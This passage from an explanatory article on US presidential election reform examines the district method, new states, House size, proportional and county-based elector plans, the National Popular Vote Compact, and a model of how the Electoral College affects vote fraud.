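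| 2008 | Obama (D) | 242–193 | 301–237 | 365–173 |
| 2012 | Obama (D) | 209–226 | 264–274 | 332–206 |
| 2016 | Clinton (D) | 205–230 | 248–290 | 232–306 |
| 2020 | Biden (D) | 224–211 | 277–261 | 306–232 |
| 2024 | Trump (R) | 205–230 | 246–292 | 226–312 |

The district method would have kept both actual inversions, in 2000 and 2016, and added a third in 2012. The group National Popular Vote also counts three up to 2020, but it opposes the district method and has a reason to emphasise its failures. Cervas, an academic who studied many different reforms, finds that the district method would have produced five inversions in the 16 elections from 1956 to 2016, when the actual system produced two. Removing each state's two extra electors doesn't reduce the district method's total.

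Districts are still winner-take-all, and Democrats waste many votes by winning city districts with very large margins. In 2012, they also faced maps that Republicans had drawn in several large states after winning control there in 2010. Different campaigns might have changed some of these results.

National Popular Vote calculates that in 2020 only 72 of the 435 districts, or 17%, were decided by eight percentage points or less, while the dozen states that were equally close had 31% of the population. These figures cast doubt on supporters' hope that the district method would make campaigns pay attention to more of the country.

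### When district lines would help choose the president

If every state used the district method, whoever draws a state's congressional map would resemble the chair in the formal model. Mapmakers know how each precinct has voted and can group voters accordingly. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts cannot decide whether a map is too partisan. Federal law also doesn't stop states from redrawing their maps more than once a decade.

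In 2025, Texas Republicans drew a map intended to win them five more House seats in the 2026 elections. California's voters then approved a map intended to do the same for Democrats, and several other states also redrew their districts. These maps have no effect on presidential elections under winner-take-all.

Under the district method, the Texas map would have given Trump three more electors in 2024, because he carried 27 of the old districts and would have carried 30 of the new ones. The map targeted five districts, but Trump had already carried two of them while they elected Democrats to the House. A few such maps can matter in a close election. In the 2012 calculation, Obama would have won if six more districts had voted for him.

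A state could also combine districts with winner-take-all by giving all its electors to the candidate who carries the most districts. Texas, for example, could award its 40 electors to the winner of most of its 38 congressional districts. It could also draw 40 districts just for presidential elections, which Congress would find harder to regulate because its power over House elections wouldn't cover them. A candidate could win 21 of 40 equal districts, and therefore all the state's electors, with little more than a quarter of its votes.

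No state has adopted such a rule, but it would be much more powerful than the district method. In 2012, Romney lost Pennsylvania, Ohio, Michigan and Wisconsin but carried most of the districts in each.

| Rule in these four states in 2012 | Obama | Romney |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all by state vote (actual) | 332 | 206 |
| District method | 293 | 245 |
| All electors to the winner of most districts | 268 | 270 |

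A court might strike down the rule. In *Gray v. Sanders* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia system that decided statewide primaries by counting counties instead of votes. The Court added that giving each county a weight proportional to its population would not have solved the problem. It is less clear how the ruling applies to presidential electors, because a state legislature may choose them without a popular vote.

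### Adding states

Congress can change the partition by admitting new states, each of which gets at least three electors. Colorado's admission in August 1876 decided that year's presidential election. Its legislature appointed three electors for Rutherford Hayes, who beat Samuel Tilden by 185 electoral votes to 184. Without Colorado, there would have been 366 electors, and Tilden's 184 votes would have been a majority even with every disputed vote going to Hayes.

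In 1889 and 1890, six western states entered the Union: North Dakota, South Dakota, Montana, Washington, Idaho and Wyoming. Republicans expected to do well in most of them and had pushed to divide the Dakota Territory in two, which gave the area two extra senators and therefore two extra electors. Wyoming had about 63,000 people, little more than a third of the population of an average congressional district.

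In 1892, Harrison won 15 of the six states' 20 electors but lost the election. Four years later, the Democrat William Jennings Bryan carried five of the six. So the plan's partisan benefit in presidential elections was brief, although the extra electors are permanent. In 2000, George W. Bush won both Dakotas and had 271 electoral votes. If the Dakotas had been a single state with the same two House seats, he would have had 269 of 536 electoral votes, the minimum needed to win.

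In 2020, a law review note proposed a much more extreme use of this power, in which Congress would divide most of the District of Columbia into 127 states. Each would have about 5,400 people and three electors, for a total of 381 electors. If the House stayed at 435 members, there would be 792 electors nationwide, so the new states would be 16 short of a majority. The aim, however, was to give the new states enough votes to amend the Constitution, including to replace the Electoral College with a popular vote.

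The Constitution lets Congress admit states by ordinary law. The main limits are political, including the Senate filibuster and the risk that the other party will admit states of its own when it takes power. A later Congress can't undo an admission the way Michigan's Republicans repealed the district law.

### The size of the House

Congress also sets the size of the House, which has had 435 members since 1913, apart from a brief increase when Alaska and Hawaii became states. A larger House would give big states more electors and make the two extra electors each state gets less important.

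In 2000, the states that Al Gore carried had 13 more House seats than the states that George W. Bush carried, but Bush led by 17 among the electors that don't depend on House seats. If Gore's lead in House seats had grown in proportion to the size of the House, it would have matched Bush's lead of 17 at about 570 seats.

The exact result depends on how the seats are rounded. In 2003, Michael Neubauer and Joel Zeitlin recalculated the election for many House sizes and found that Gore would have won with any large enough House, but that between roughly 500 and 600 seats the winner changed back and forth, and some sizes produced a tie.

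A larger House would not have helped Hillary Clinton in 2016, because Trump won more states and those states had more House seats in total. Cervas tested a House sized at the cube root of the population, about 676 members, and found that no realistic increase would have changed the result. Changing the size of the House is therefore a weak way for a party to try to win a particular election, because it matters only when the electoral vote is very close and the party would have to change the law before knowing which states it will carry.

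Congress can also influence the weights by doing nothing. It failed to reapportion the House after the 1920 census, so the weights in the 1924 and 1928 elections were still based on populations from 1910.

### Dividing electors in other ways

Cervas also compared several reforms that keep the states but change their weights or how they award electors. He applied each to the two-party vote in past elections.

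| Method | Inversions |
|---|---|
| Current system | 4 of 38 |
| Winner-take-all without the two extra electors | 3 of 38 |
| Winner-take-all with states weighted by population | 3 of 38 |
| Whole electors in proportion to each state's vote | 2 of 38 |
| The same, without the two extra electors | 3 of 38 |
| Fractions of electors in proportion to each state's vote | 3 of 38 |
| The same, without the two extra electors | 1 of 38 |
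| District method, 1956–2016 only | 5 of 16 |

Most of the reforms produce inversions about as often as the current system, though in different years. Dividing electors into fractions and removing the two extra electors each state gets comes closest to a national vote. But this would need a constitutional amendment, and an amendment could introduce a national vote instead.

The County-Elector Plan is a more recent proposal that a state could adopt by itself. The leading candidate in each county gets a share of the state's electors equal to the county's share of the state's votes. The state then adds up each candidate's shares and rounds the totals. In Delaware in 2016, New Castle County cast 59% of the votes, so its winner, Clinton, would have received 1.78 of the state's three electors. Trump won the other two counties and would have received 1.22. These totals round to two electors for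 Clinton and one for Trump.

If every state had used the plan in 2016, Clinton would have won by 282 to 256, and 41 states would have split their electors. County borders rarely change, so legislatures would find it hard to gerrymander them. But counties would still be winner-take-all, so inversions would still be possible. One election is little evidence of how often they would happen.

Under the plan, voting for a candidate in a county that is safe for the other party can also hurt that candidate. A Republican who votes in Los Angeles County increases the county's share of California's electors, and the Democrat wins that whole share. Unless the county is close, Republicans there would help their candidate more by leaving the presidential part of the ballot blank.

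Jefferson's objection to districts applies to this plan too. If Texas, Florida and Georgia alone had adopted it in 2016, Clinton would have gained 38 electors in those states, all of which Trump carried, and won by 270 to 268.

### The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact would leave the states and their electors in place but make the division of voters irrelevant. Its members agree to give all their electors to the candidate with the most votes nationwide. The agreement takes effect only when the members have at least 270 electoral votes, enough to give that candidate a majority whatever the other states do. This condition also deals with Jefferson's objection, because no state has to stop giving all its electors to its own voters' choice until enough others do the same.

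In November 2026, the compact's members were 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes, according to National Popular Vote (2026). They include Virginia, whose switch to winner-take-all in 1800 helped to spread it. The compact was 48 votes short, but Democrats had just won full control of the governments of five states outside it, with 61 votes in total: Pennsylvania (19), Michigan (15), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6).

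The compact can therefore reach 270 if one of Arizona, Wisconsin or Nevada stays out, provided the other four states join. If Pennsylvania or Michigan stays out, it needs votes from elsewhere. *Blue tsunami may have outsized 2028 impact as left eyes Electoral College* (Gooding, 2026) also mentions New Hampshire, which has four votes, as a possible member. Its votes could help replace Michigan's but would not be enough to replace Pennsylvania's.

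It is uncertain whether Democrats will use this opportunity. The political scientist Thad Kousser told Gooding that they would probably focus on the cost of living, housing and health care, especially since Trump also won the popular vote in 2024. Vikram Amar, a law professor and one of the idea's leading proponents, considers it "nonsensical" to talk of using the compact in 2028, because states need much more time to prepare. He also thinks that adopting it without Republican states would be a mistake, because the public has to see it as fair to both parties.

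The main legal dispute concerns a clause of the Constitution that forbids states to make compacts without Congress's consent. The Supreme Court has interpreted this to cover only agreements that increase the states' power and reduce the federal government's. Supporters argue that the compact doesn't do this, because *McPherson* already lets each legislature choose its method. Opponents reply that the member states would together decide every election, so other states' electors could never affect the result. Amar told Gooding that the compact may need Congress's approval. Fund (2026), in *Democrats' Midterm Gains Could Trigger National Popular Vote Compact Before 2028*, warns of constitutional challenges and disputes over the integrity of elections.

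The compact could also be unstable. With all five new states it would have 283 electoral votes, and it would fall below 270 if either Pennsylvania or Michigan left. A withdrawal in the last six months of a presidential term can't affect the election already under way. But at other times, a new majority in one legislature could suspend the compact, much as Michigan's Republicans ended the district law after one election.

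### The case for fixed states

One argument for keeping the present system is that state borders are very hard to manipulate. A party that controls Texas can redraw its congressional districts in a few weeks, but it can't change the state's borders on its own. The Constitution forbids Congress to divide or combine existing states without the consent of their legislatures. The last state formed from part of another was West Virginia, which separated from Virginia in 1863, during the Civil War.

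This is a good argument against the district method, but not against a national vote, which has no internal borders to manipulate. Cervas mentions a separate concern about a national vote, that a close result could lead to a recount in every state, which might take months. Under the current system, a recount usually matters in only one or two states.

In *Electoral College and Election Fraud*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) argue that the Electoral College also discourages fraud. Stolen votes are most useful in closely divided states, where the other party has officials, judges and election workers who can stop the theft. In a national popular vote, a vote stolen in a safe state would be just as useful as one stolen in a close state, and the party that dominates the safe state could steal it more easily.

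In one example, party R has 24%, 44% and 64% of the vote in three equally large states. It wins only one state and gets 44% of all votes. To win the state where it has 44%, it has to switch 6% of the votes there from its opponent to itself. To win the national count, it has to switch 6% of all votes, such as 18% of the votes in its strongest state.

Suppose that switching a vote takes the cooperation of three randomly chosen people who all support R, and that even then it works only 70% of the time. R can then switch the following share of the votes in each state:

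- In the middle state, 0.7 × 0.44³ = 5.96%, just less than the 6% it needs.
- In its strongest state, 0.7 × 0.64³ = 18.35%, just more than the 18% it needs.

So R can steal the national vote but not the Electoral College. The example depends on the exact numbers, however. If switching a vote worked 71% of the time, R could steal the election under either system. R would also have to take half of its opponent's votes in its strongest state, which would be hard to hide.

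Egorov and Sonin's general model lets both parties cheat and includes the cost of cheating. In it, the Electoral College deters fraud better when parties have plenty of resources but can steal only a few votes in each place. A national vote deters fraud better when votes are easy to steal but organising the fraud is expensive, because a party then has to change many more votes to win. Greater political polarisation doesn't change which system deters fraud better.

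In 2020, switching about 21,500 ballots from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, in the right proportions across Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, would have produced a tie in the Electoral College. Overturning Biden's national popular-vote lead would have required switching about 3.5 million.

Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that they can't easily test their theory, because few countries elect a powerful president by anything other than a popular vote. They also assume that the states are arranged symmetrically, so that without fraud the Electoral College and the popular vote always have the same winner. They therefore can't use the model to compare the benefit of protection against fraud with the risk of an inversion.

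Their warning applies most directly to the compact, which would add up votes nationally but leave the counting to the states. They argue that a national vote would need a powerful national election authority. The compact doesn't create one, and doing so would probably require an act of Congress. A smaller risk of fraud is a better reason to improve supervision in safe states than to keep a system in which votes there rarely affect the result.
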